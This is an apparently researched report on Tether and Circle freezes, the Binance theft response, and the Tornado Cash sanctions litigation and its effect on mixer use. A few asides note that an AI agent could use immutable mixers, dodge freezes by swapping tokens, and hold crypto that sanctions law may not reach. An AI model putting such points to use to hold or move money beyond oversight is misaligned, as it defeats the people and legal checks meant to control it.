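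The absence of a flag doesn't prove innocence, because the labels don't cover most of the addresses. Labelling companies had flagged only 506 of the 9,742 addresses that Tether still has frozen, or about 5%, and hardly anyone believes that the owners of the other 95% are all innocent.

Still, labelling companies flagged the released addresses far less often than the others. Four of the released addresses have a flag, but about 68 would if the rates were the same. Tether may be correcting its mistakes, or it may just refuse to release any flagged address. The ledger doesn't show which, because it records that Tether released an address but not why.

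So the 1,303 releases are a rough guide to the number of mistaken freezes. Some may have followed a settlement or a closed investigation rather than a mistake, but some wrongly frozen addresses are never released because their holders don't appeal or their appeals fail. Bitquery suspects that such cases are most common among small balances, since an address holding $600 isn't worth anyone's time. Nearly 1,500 frozen addresses held less than $1,000.

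Released addresses on Ethereum had held $1.3 million on average, about twice the average for all frozen Ethereum addresses. That is what one would expect if owners who can pay lawyers get their addresses released more often, but a few very large balances could also produce it. On Tron, released addresses had held less than average.

The median wait for release was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. Only about one in five releases came within 30 days on either chain. These medians leave out everyone who is still waiting, so they understate how long a typical wrongly frozen holder goes without the money. This matters most for Tron, because most of Tether's freezes there are recent. An address frozen in March 2026 could not have waited 386 days by August. In 2026 Tether has already released three times as many Tron addresses as in all of 2025.

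Circle has reversed 27.6% of its freezes on Ethereum, compared with 11.3% for Tether, though Circle has made far fewer freezes. Circle may make mistakes more often, correct a larger share of them, or base more of its freezes on legal orders that eventually lapse. Bitquery gives no amounts or waiting times for Circle, so nobody can calculate an escape share for USDC from the study.

### The Binance theft

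The response to the Binance theft was much faster than in any of Bitquery's groups. On 29 October 2026, starting at about 20:05 UTC, thieves emptied the exchange's hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets it uses to pay withdrawals. They took $6.36 billion on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, and finds evidence that the thieves had compromised the system that signs the wallets' payments.

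Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep in the Binance hack, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which draws on TRM's analysis. Together, these freezes covered 28% of the stolen funds. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) puts Tether's eventual total at over 1.5 billion USDT. TRM's Ari Redbord said in an interview that the two issuers had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026).

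The 1.5 billion USDT is more than a quarter of everything Bitquery found at frozen addresses over nearly nine years. Tether clearly can act within an hour, but here the victim was a company it deals with constantly, and the stolen money left wallets that everyone knew to be Binance's, so nobody had to spend weeks establishing that a crime had taken place or which addresses to look at. A pensioner who reports a scam address has neither advantage.

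Issuers also make mistakes when they freeze wallets quickly. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, notes that some of the wallets the issuers targeted did not belong to the hackers. The waits that Bitquery measured suggest it will take time to find out how many bystanders lost access to their money.

What the thieves kept depended largely on which assets an issuer could freeze. After the first round of freezes, they still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze. Only issuers stopped any funds, with one small exception. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) describes how the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used its emergency powers to recover $30 million, about 0.5% of the haul.

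TRM estimates that about $2.7 billion was frozen. Adding the $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin gives $5.1 billion, which leaves roughly $1.3 billion of the theft in neither group. Some of that could be in other tokens, or could have moved on before TRM counted. The share of stolen stablecoins that wasn't frozen can't be calculated, because it isn't known how much of the stolen money was originally in USDT and USDC.

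Price changes complicate the comparison further. TRM valued the haul at $6.36 billion when the thieves took it and at $6.23 billion by the time it reported, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). Crypto prices then fell steeply in November. At 19 November prices, about $63,800 for a bitcoin and $1,805 for an ether, the same coins would have been worth $1.9 billion. A lower estimate of what the thieves hold therefore does not prove that anyone recovered coins. The frozen dollar tokens kept their value, so if they and the full haul are both valued at current prices, the frozen share rises even when issuers freeze nothing more.

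### How much is frozen, and how much Binance has back

Several totals for the frozen money are in circulation, and they overlap:

- **30 October:** about $3 billion, in Binance's own count. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) explains that this combined the work of all its partners and didn't show how much the US Secret Service had frozen.
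- **12 November:** more than $2.7 billion, which Sinkewicz (2026), in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, credits to American authorities.
- **19 November:** about $2.85 billion in the hands of 18 companies. This figure comes from Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026).
- **23 November:** more than $2.9 billion, from the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026).

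These are mostly the same tokens, counted by different parties. "Frozen by US authorities" largely means that the issuers froze the tokens with the authorities' help. The Justice Department says only that the United States "assisted". The figures for 19 and 23 November both come to about 45% of the theft.

The Justice Department's total is also the broadest, since it covers "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of crypto and doesn't say how much falls under each. These differ a great deal from the victim's point of view:

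| Status | What it means | Binance theft, as of 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The issuer blocks the address, and the thief's key can no longer move the token | Most of the roughly $2.85 billion |
| Under a court order | A court forbids the company to unfreeze or release the tokens | The frozen tokens at 18 companies (Abu Dhabi), including USDC that an American court also restrained |
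| Seized | A government has taken control of the value | Part of the US total, with no separate figure |
| Forfeited | A court has made the government the owner | Nothing yet in the US case, which covers over $1.1 billion |
| Returned | The victim has the money back | Part of the US total, with no separate figure |

The US forfeiture case over Circle's frozen USDC covers about 17% of what the thieves took. That is more than the 823 million USDC Circle froze on the first night, so Circle must have frozen at least $275 million more afterwards. Prosecutors filed the case 25 days after the theft and 11 days after a US court ordered the tokens to stay frozen. That was fast compared with earlier USDT cases, in which the government took most of a year to get a warrant.

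Binance also obtained two kinds of court order in Abu Dhabi. One is the order requiring Circle and 17 other companies, including USD1 stablecoin issuer World Liberty Financial, to keep stolen tokens frozen. Basis Desk reports that the issuers and custodians had wanted a formal legal framework before they would return the tokens. Circle and Tether were willing to block the money within an hour after a phone call or a message, but handing it to somebody else is riskier, because a company that returns tokens to the wrong claimant may have to pay the right one out of its own funds.

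The other order is a worldwide freezing order against the alleged thieves, covering assets of up to $6.5 billion. Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*, quotes the law firm Gibson Dunn as calling it potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind. That limit is slightly more than the entire theft, but it doesn't measure how much has been found. The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) rightly warns that the order doesn't mean the money has been recovered.

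Unlike Tether's blacklist, the order "freezes" assets by forbidding people to move them, and it relies on their fear of punishment. *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that Binance's side had legal notices delivered on the blockchain to about 26,000 addresses so that holders can't plead ignorance. The notices include messages carried by Bitcoin transactions, which *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes as a test of whether courts can reach coins that no central party can freeze.

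North Korean hackers are unlikely to comply with an order from a judge in Abu Dhabi, but the notices could still affect the people the hackers deal with. An exchange or trader who accepts coins from one of the 26,000 addresses will find it harder to claim they didn't know the coins were stolen, and many exchanges have assets that a court can reach. This would make the bitcoin harder to sell, but it wouldn't freeze it.

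Despite the order, launderers were getting closer by late November to cashing out part of the haul through little-known services, researchers told Reuters (AsiaOne, *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*, 2026).

### Thefts that left issuers little to freeze

Issuers had much less success in two other exchange thefts. In September 2026, thieves robbed the exchange Bitget and converted most of what they took into ether before any freeze. Issuers froze only about $318,000.

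In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in Ethereum tokens from the exchange Bybit. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* (2025) called it the largest such theft on record at the time. Most of the stolen money was ether, so even an instant response from Tether and Circle would have made little difference. A stablecoin issuer can freeze the funds only if the thieves later exchange the ether for its token.

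Asset type thus limits how much a freeze can catch, and speed determines how much of that the issuer actually freezes. At Bybit the limit was close to zero from the first minute. At Bitget it fell while the issuers were still beginning to respond. The Binance thieves left more than $2 billion in USDT and USDC for at least 37 minutes, and lost it. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of speed from the other things that made Binance unusual, such as its size and its close contacts with both issuers and the Secret Service.

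It is also unclear why the Binance thieves didn't convert more of their stablecoins in time, though the amount was probably one reason. Anyone who tries to exchange a billion dollars' worth of tokens within minutes soon runs out of buyers at a reasonable price. A holder with a few thousand dollars doesn't have this problem. Ethereum adds about 185 blocks in 37 minutes, and a small exchange of USDT for ether needs only one. The fastest large freeze on record would therefore have been too slow to stop a small holder, human or software, who had reason to expect it.

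## The Tornado Cash sanctions and the court ruling against them

Stablecoin issuers can't freeze ether, and a thief who holds it can use a mixer to hide where it came from. In August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, added the Ethereum mixer Tornado Cash to its sanctions list. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had no power to sanction the mixer's main contracts, because nobody can own them. OFAC took Tornado Cash off its list four months later.

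### How the pools work

Tornado Cash's central part is a set of smart contracts called pools, each of which takes deposits of one kind of coin in one fixed amount. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), the appeals court's opinion, uses the 100-ether pool as an example. A user pays in 100 ether from one address and later withdraws 100 ether to another. All deposits are the same size, so the amount doesn't reveal which deposit a withdrawal belongs to. If five people have each paid in 100 ether and one of them withdraws, an observer who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of guessing who it was. If only one person has deposited, the observer knows who withdrew, so the pool hides people only if many use it at once.

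The contract must pay only people who have paid in, and pay them only once per deposit, without learning which deposit is theirs. It does this in three steps:

1. **Deposit.** The user's software picks two random numbers, which together form a secret note. It hashes them into a fingerprint and sends this with the ether. The contract adds the fingerprint to a public list.
2. **Proof.** To withdraw, the software sends a zero-knowledge proof that the user knows the two numbers behind one of the fingerprints on the list. The proof doesn't show which one.
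3. **Check for repeats.** The software also hashes one of the two numbers separately and sends the result. The contract stores it and refuses any later withdrawal that comes with the same one. Without the note, nobody can match this second fingerprint to the first.

Willett describes the note more simply, as a password that the contract verifies. If users really sent the contract a password, it would appear on the public ledger and anyone could match it to a deposit. The simplification doesn't affect the legal argument. The contract doesn't check who is withdrawing, so an AI agent can use it too.

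A withdrawal requires a fee in ether, and a new address has none. Third parties called relayers can submit the withdrawal and pay the fee, then deduct the fee and their own charge from the 100 ether. They never hold the user's money. Relayers mattered in court because they were the part of the system that brought in income. A separate contract keeps a register of relayers, collects a charge from them on most withdrawals, and pays it to people who have locked up a token called TORN.

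### How the developers gave up control

Developers including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov put the first Tornado Cash contracts on Ethereum in 2019. They could change the pools' code until 2020, when they permanently gave up that power. Willett describes a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, in which at least twenty contracts, including the pools, became immutable.

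The ceremony was separate from the step in which the developers gave up control. Proofs of this type depend on a set of starting numbers, and anyone who knew how those numbers were generated could forge proofs and empty the pools. In a trusted setup, many people take turns mixing in a random secret and then destroying it. Nobody can forge a proof as long as at least one of them destroyed their secret, so it helps to have over a thousand volunteers. The developers then installed the finished numbers and gave up control by transferring the pools' operator role to an address for which nobody has a key.

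The developers then announced a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members vote with tokens, in this case TORN. The DAO can start new projects and change optional features, but it has no control over the pools. Most TORN holders have never registered to vote.

### The 2022 designation

OFAC's power came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, the Act allows him to block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in 2015, uses this power against people who carry out or support serious cyber attacks from abroad.

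On 8 August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash under that order. By Willett's count, the listing covered its website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable. OFAC had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, in May. Crowell's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, called this the first listing of "a non-entity software protocol", but OFAC said it was sanctioning an organisation that ran a mixing service. Either way, the listing barred Americans from using the pools without a licence.

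The U.S. Treasury (2022) announced that criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. The thefts it itemised come to much less, about $559 million:

- $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking unit
- $96 million from the theft at the Harmony bridge
- $7.8 million from a theft at Nomad

This is 8% of the $7 billion. That total is more likely to be all the money that passed through the mixer than only the criminal part. Willett cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering.

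In November 2022 OFAC replaced this listing with a new one that named 53 Ethereum addresses and added a second ground, support for the North Korean government. It based that ground on another of Obama's orders, Executive Order 13722 of 2016. A 2016 statute on North Korea sanctions gives the president the same blocking powers as IEEPA.

The *Order* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas sets out OFAC's evidence. Lazarus had stolen more than $600 million in crypto in one theft. The main address it used sent 2,001 ether to a second address, which sent 2,000 of them into Tornado Cash in batches of 100. Anyone could see these deposits, because the mixer hides only which withdrawals match them. OFAC tied Lazarus to North Korea's main intelligence bureau and found that the country increasingly used cybercrime to pay for its weapons programmes. OFAC also alleged that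 the mixer had helped launder $100 million from another Lazarus theft.

OFAC argued that Tornado Cash had given North Korea material support by laundering money for its hackers. OFAC did not claim that North Korea owned or controlled Tornado Cash.

### The first ruling went to the government

Six users sued in September 2022. Tyler Almeida had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine because he feared Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale had started using it after someone linked his crypto activity to his physical address. The plaintiffs argued that Tornado Cash was not a person OFAC could list, that the pools were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them.

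On 17 August 2023 Judge Robert Pitman ruled against them on all three points. He found that the founders, the developers and the DAO together formed an association, because they shared a common purpose, advertised jobs and kept a fund to pay contributors. Many TORN holders never vote, but he accepted the government's comparison with a company, which still exists when shareholders skip the annual meeting.

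Pitman relied on OFAC's regulations, which define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". He considered a pool a standing offer that anyone can accept by using it, and compared it to a vending machine, as the plaintiffs had. He found that the DAO had an interest in this property because relayers handled almost 84% of transactions, and the charges on them gave the DAO a regular income.

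Pitman also deferred heavily to OFAC. Under the precedent he followed, courts accept an agency's reading of its own regulations in national security matters unless that reading is plainly inconsistent with the regulations.

### The appeals court's reasoning

The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed this on 26 November 2024. In the meantime the Supreme Court had decided *Loper Bright*, which overturned a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves. Willett therefore began with the word "property" in the Act rather than with OFAC's definition of it. His main argument has five steps:

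1. IEEPA lets the president block property but doesn't define the word, so it has its ordinary meaning.
2. Dictionaries from around the time of the Act, and the Supreme Court, define property as something that can have an owner.
3. An owner has at least some control over a thing, and above all the right to exclude other people from it.
4. Nobody can exclude anyone from the immutable pools, or change or remove them.
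5. The pools are therefore not property, and OFAC can't block them.

To support the fourth step, Willett points out that the pools kept running after OFAC listed them, so the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Withdrawals still worked for ether but not for USDC, because Circle had blocked the listed addresses. This exception doesn't help OFAC's case, since Circle controls USDC but not the pools.

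The end of deference changed Willett's starting point, but it may not have decided the case. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, and IEEPA expressly allows regulations to include definitions. Willett left open whether OFAC's definition deserved any weight, and argued that the pools fell outside it too. OFAC's examples, such as bank deposits, ships and patents, are all things people can own. He read the catch-all phrases, including the one about contracts, as covering only other things that people can own.

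He then gave separate reasons why the pools were neither contracts nor services. A contract needs at least two parties. Someone who runs a mixer and can change it can offer to mix deposits, and a customer accepts by sending ether. An immutable pool has no operator to make or accept an offer. It also can't be a standing offer from the developers, because whoever makes such an offer can withdraw it until the other side has performed, and the developers can't withdraw the pools. The owner of a vending machine, by contrast, can restock, unplug or destroy it.

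Willett used a law dictionary that defines a service as involving human effort, which the pools do not need. He considered them tools for providing a service. Even if Tornado Cash were entitled to the service, it would not own the pools, just as a client entitled to legal advice does not own the lawyer.

The two courts also disagreed about the money. Willett found that the relayer charges came from the register, which can be altered, and not from the pools. The charges went to people who had locked up TORN, and the government had not shown that any of them were foreign nationals. He also saw nothing in the record to suggest that Tornado Cash itself received anything.

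### How well the reasoning holds up

Pitman describes the economics of the fees more accurately than Willett does. Relayers have no work without the pools, so a charge on relayers is in effect a charge on withdrawals. Willett misses this because he looks at each contract separately. But profiting from something is different from owning it. The plaintiffs gave the example of a power company, which earns more in hot weather but doesn't own the weather. Pitman answered that the company does own its equipment. The equipment is a fair comparison for the relayer register, which Tornado Cash's developers created in alterable form, but the pools are more like the weather.

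On closer examination, the vending machine comparison also supports the appeals court. A real machine is still property after its owner locks it and throws away the key, because someone else can break the lock or carry the machine off. Nobody can take over an abandoned pool in this way.

A more practical objection is that the ruling rewards developers for making a harmful tool unstoppable. A mixer remains open to sanctions if its developers keep the ability to block thieves, so they can protect it from sanctions by giving up that ability. Willett acknowledges "real-world downsides" and suggests that Congress could update the law, which predates the modern internet.

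The fourth step, that nobody can exclude anyone, is weaker than the opinion suggests. Willett writes that smart contract accounts "do not require validators", but calls to a contract go through validators like any other payment, and enough of them acting together could block withdrawals. His claim therefore holds for the pools' code but not for Ethereum as a whole. This probably wouldn't have changed the result, since Tornado Cash itself has no power to block withdrawals.

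The court also didn't address the ether inside the pools, which clearly is property. IEEPA covers "transactions involving" property in which a foreign national has an interest, and Lazarus was on the sanctions list before Tornado Cash was. Americans who knowingly deal in Lazarus's ether can therefore still break the law. It is harder to say whether an innocent user's withdrawal involves Lazarus's property because both deposits were in the same pool. The court didn't have to decide that, since the government had built its case on the pools themselves.

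Inverse Condemnation (2024), a property-law blog, accepted the court's conclusion but thought that immutable contracts fit poorly with traditional ideas of property. The law firm Steptoe, in *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions*, found the line between mutable and immutable contracts unclear. A pool's code might be impossible to alter but look up its rules in a second contract that somebody can alter. The pool would then be immutable in form, but that person could still decide who may use it.

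### What OFAC can still sanction

Willett expressly took no position on whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that OFAC can list, or on whether it has an interest in the pools. The ruling therefore protects much less than the whole of Tornado Cash:

| Target | Position after *Van Loon* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | OFAC can list them | Roman Semenov |
| A company that runs a mixer | OFAC can list it | Blender.io |
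| A DAO | Undecided on appeal; Pitman treated one as part of an entity | The holders of TORN who vote |
| A contract that somebody can alter | Probably open to sanctions if a foreign person has an interest in it | The relayer register |
| An immutable contract | Not property, at least in the Fifth Circuit | The 100-ether pool |
| A listed person's ether in a pool | Blocked in law, but nobody can freeze it there | Lazarus's deposits |

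WorldECR (2025), a trade-controls journal, reports that OFAC extended the sanctions to both Semenov and Storm in August 2023. The report looks wrong about Storm and seems to confuse the sanctions with the charges American prosecutors brought against both men that month.

Some developers cannot easily avoid sanctions by making their contracts immutable. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires a DAO's contracts to be open to upgrades, but a DAO that complies may bring its contracts under OFAC's authority. Developers who make a contract immutable also lose the ability to fix bugs through upgrades.

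*Van Loon* gives little protection to an AI agent's own money, because whoever has the private key to an address can exclude everyone else from the ether there, and so can easily own it. OFAC would have difficulty saying whose money it is. Its regulations define a person as an individual or an entity, and an entity as a partnership, association, company or other organisation. A program acting alone doesn't obviously fit any of these. OFAC would have to list the people behind the agent and treat the ether as theirs, which works if such people exist and investigators can find them. If nobody is behind the agent, it isn't clear that IEEPA applies to the money at all.

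### The delisting and the final judgment

The appeals court sent the case back to Pitman with instructions to grant the users' motion. Lawyers disagreed about how much of the listing this would remove. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) interpreted the ruling as leaving the designation of Tornado Cash itself in place. Steptoe thought the order invalidated the whole designation.

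The Treasury did not appeal (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). On 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, citing the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise (quoted in Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2025). It presented the removal as its own choice rather than as something the court had required. It also told Americans to be cautious about transactions that might benefit North Korea or malicious hackers.

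On the same day, government lawyers told Pitman in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. If he had agreed, he would not have entered a judgment, and OFAC could have listed Tornado Cash again without violating one. The users objected that the Treasury had left itself free to do that.

Pitman sided with the users in late April. He noted that the government had not ruled out new sanctions. According to Protos' *Tornado Cash is safe from US sanctions, says court*, he thought it might "reenact precisely the same" designation. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory* quotes his order, which declares the designation unlawful, sets it aside and permanently bars the government from enforcing it. The ruling confirmed Steptoe's reading.

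The order forbids only enforcement of the designation that Pitman set aside. OFAC could still try a new listing limited to, say, the relayer register, with better evidence of who profits from it. DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* read the order more broadly, concluding that the government can never sanction the protocol again.

Pitman's judgment removed the 2022 designation for everyone, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning binds only the federal courts in its three states. Coin Center, a crypto policy group, had also sued over the sanctions, lost in a Florida district court in 2023, and appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. A Treasury win there would have left two appeals courts in disagreement, which is a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

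That didn't happen, because the Treasury and Coin Center agreed to end the case. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to* (2025) reports that the government again argued that the delisting had made the dispute moot, this time in a joint motion with Coin Center. On 3 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit vacated the Florida ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*.

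*Van Loon* is therefore the only appeals court decision on the designation. OFAC could list another immutable mixer and try to defend the listing in a different court, but users in Texas could challenge it in federal court there, where the precedent is binding.

### Treasury policy and Congress since the ruling

In March 2026, the Treasury sent Congress a report on new ways for financial firms to counter illicit finance in digital assets, as required by the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law of 2025 (U.S. Treasury, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Crypto mixers gain recognition in US Treasury assessment*, the report acknowledges that people may lawfully use mixers to hide their wealth, business payments, donations or spending habits. The report also distinguishes custodial mixers, which hold customers' money, from non-custodial ones such as Tornado Cash.

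Atlas21's *USA Treasury acknowledges legitimate uses of mixers to Congress* sees this as a shift by an agency that had classified international mixers as money laundering hubs in 2023. The tone has certainly changed, but the Treasury hasn't given up on controlling what comes out of mixers. According to Orrick (2026), the report also warns that criminals use them, sometimes together with stablecoins, on the way to ordinary money. It suggests two new powers:

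- **A "hold law".** Bitcoin Magazine's *U.S. Treasury Recognizes Legitimate Uses for Crypto Mixers* explains that this would protect financial institutions from liability if they temporarily froze suspicious digital assets.
- **A special measure under the USA PATRIOT Act.** This would let the Treasury impose conditions on certain digital asset transfers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US Treasury Highlights Privacy Benefits of Crypto Mixers in Report to Congress*.

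A hold law would avoid the problem in *Van Loon* because it gives power to an institution that has custody of the assets, so the pool doesn't have to be anyone's property. An exchange could hold ether that came from a mixer while it made enquiries, but it couldn't stop the withdrawal from the pool or hold ether that never reached an exchange. The special measure could avoid the problem in the same way if its conditions bind banks and exchanges, as the Act's existing special measures do.

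Congress doesn't appear to have taken up Willett's suggestion that it update IEEPA. Its main crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, passed the House in 2025 by 294 votes to 134, but on 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking it up. Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing for the bill in November, EconoTimes reported.

OFAC continues to sanction crypto businesses that have owners. In September 2026 it sanctioned BitBank, a digital asset exchange. The U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime* identifies Babak Zanjani, an Iranian financier already under sanctions, as the man who controls it. A company like this has no defence under *Van Loon*, because somebody owns it and can shut it down.

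## What the sanctions did to mixer use, and the prosecution of developers

Tornado Cash's ether pools kept working the whole time the mixer was on OFAC's sanctions list, from August 2022 to March 2025, but most of their users left. Weekly deposits on Ethereum fell by about three-quarters and did not pick up in the three months after the delisting. Courts have convicted two of the mixer's three founders, and a New York judge has sentenced the two men behind a Bitcoin mixer to prison.

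### Deposits, withdrawals and newcomers

Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, collected every deposit and withdrawal in the four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Their study, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published, compares average weeks before and after the listing:

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before 8 August 2022 | From then to December 2023 | Change |
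|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The listing almost certainly caused most of this decline. Use dropped abruptly when OFAC announced it, and the value of TORN, the mixer's voting token, fell by about 60% over the next few days, compared with 40% when an attacker seized control of the DAO's votes in May 2023.

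Some people would have kept using the mixer even if every American had obeyed, because the sanctions mainly bind Americans. The ledger doesn't show anyone's nationality, so Brownworth and colleagues could measure how much people used the mixer but not how many of them broke the law.

*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) covers the first weeks more closely. Daily deposits fell by about 83%. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses still deposited 47,057 ether, worth $62.6 million, and only 75 of them had used the mixer before. They deposited an average of about $128,500 each, a large sum for someone who only wants to keep a donation private. Activity on Typhoon Network, a smaller rival mixer, rose only slightly, so the missing users don't seem to have gone there.

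Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, extended the count to 19 June 2025 and added two chains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. Use fell on both in the same week, although they have weaker ties to American companies. After the delisting, deposits, withdrawals and the number of new users stayed flat. The abstract mentions a partial recovery, but the weekly data described in the paper show none. Those data end 90 days after the delisting, before Roman Storm's trial began, so they can't show whether people came back later.

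Some of the study's Ethereum figures can't be right. It gives an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week for the 135 weeks before the sanctions, or about half a million in total, but its table lists only about 202,000 for all five and a half years. The 3,800 may be a peak rather than an average, and the finding that use fell by more than 90% within a month may have the same problem. The New York Fed study's figure of 74% is more reliable.

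### Why a smaller crowd matters

A mixer's users hide among one another, so each person who leaves makes the mixer a little less useful to the rest. Cristodaro and colleagues compare the loss of users to a bank run. A sanction could in principle ruin a mixer by driving users away, even if its code kept running.

A thief who uses a mixer benefits especially from its honest users. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 deposits, of which thieves made 50. Coins that reach an exchange from the pool have a 5% chance of being stolen. If 900 honest users withdraw and stay away, the chance rises to 50%. The exchange still can't tell which deposit the coins came from, but it has a much better reason to refuse all of them.

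The usual measure of the crowd is the number of deposits not yet withdrawn, and by that measure the pools held up surprisingly well. In the table below, the middle column comes from Brownworth and colleagues, and the last column is deposits minus withdrawals, based on the Cristodaro study's counts.

| Pool | Change in average number of unclaimed deposits after the listing, to December 2023 | Unclaimed deposits, June 2025 |
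|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | +1,538 | 4,139 |
| 1 ether | +575 | 2,944 |
| 10 ether | +163 | 1,531 |
| 100 ether | −43 | 1,294 |

The middle column somewhat overstates how well the pools held up, because the earlier average includes the first months of 2020, when they were filling from almost nothing. But Brownworth and colleagues also found that after a rush of withdrawals in August 2022, the pools gradually refilled to levels near or above their earlier peaks.

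The Ethereum pools lost about a quarter of their ether after the sanctions, according to counts by Cristodaro and colleagues. The unclaimed deposits in the last column add up to about 148,000 ether, down from a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. These counts contradict their claim that the pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and went on shrinking.

Some of the unclaimed ether may belong to Americans who were afraid to withdraw it, or to people who lost their secret notes. It still helps hide other users' transactions, because an observer can't distinguish an abandoned deposit from one whose owner is waiting.

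The drop in traffic does make quick withdrawals easier to trace, though a thief who can wait for months loses much less privacy. Before the listing, an average pool took in about 42 deposits a day, and afterwards about 11. An observer who assumes that users withdraw within a day now has about a quarter as many candidate deposits to consider. Large sums are also harder to hide. Someone with 2,000 ether has to make 20 deposits in the largest pool, and 20 withdrawals soon afterwards would stand out more in a quiet week.

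The sanctions cut the mixer's use far more than its capacity to hide money, but it is less clear whether they cut laundering. Cristodaro and colleagues conclude that a legal signal alone can suppress illicit finance, but their figures count all users together and would look much the same if the honest users had left and many of the thieves had stayed.

### The website, the code host, the relayers and the USDC

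Several things around the pools made them easier to use, and somebody controlled each of those.

- **The website.** OFAC listed its address, and the main sites went offline. Brownworth and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the drop, since a website lets people use the pools without handling the contracts themselves. The developers had published the site's code, so anyone could put up a copy, and users could also reach the pools by typing commands. That is a real obstacle for most people and hardly one for a program.
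- **The code host.** GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where the developers kept the source code, removed it in August 2022 and suspended their accounts. OFAC explained the next month that Americans could copy and publish the code as long as they didn't deal with the mixer, and GitHub restored it. The contracts didn't depend on GitHub at any point, because a copy of the compiled code is on the blockchain.
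- **The relayers.** A relayer has a server and an income, so a government can threaten it. In one of Cristodaro and colleagues' examples, the relayer keeps 0.02 of the 1 ether withdrawn. Neither study counts how many gave up. If all of them did, people could still withdraw on their own, but they would first have to get ether to the new address for the fee, and that payment might give them away.
- **The USDC pools.** Circle's freeze is the only measure here that stopped a pool from working. Nobody could pay in or get their money out, whether they had stolen it or not.

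According to Cristodaro and colleagues, major wallets also disabled the mixer's interface or put warnings on it, and some node operators, which pass transactions to the network, refused to handle its traffic. Many wallets use the same compliance software on every chain, which may explain why BNB Smart Chain and Polygon lost users as well, but the study doesn't measure how much each refusal contributed. Some exchanges also blocked transfers involving the listed addresses.

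### Alexey Pertsev

Dutch police arrested Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, in August 2022, the same month as the listing. In May 2024 the district court of Oost-Brabant convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

The court's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak), attributes $1.2 billion of laundered ether to 36 thefts. A looser method of selecting thefts gives a total of $2.2 billion, less than a third of the $7 billion that the US Treasury claimed.

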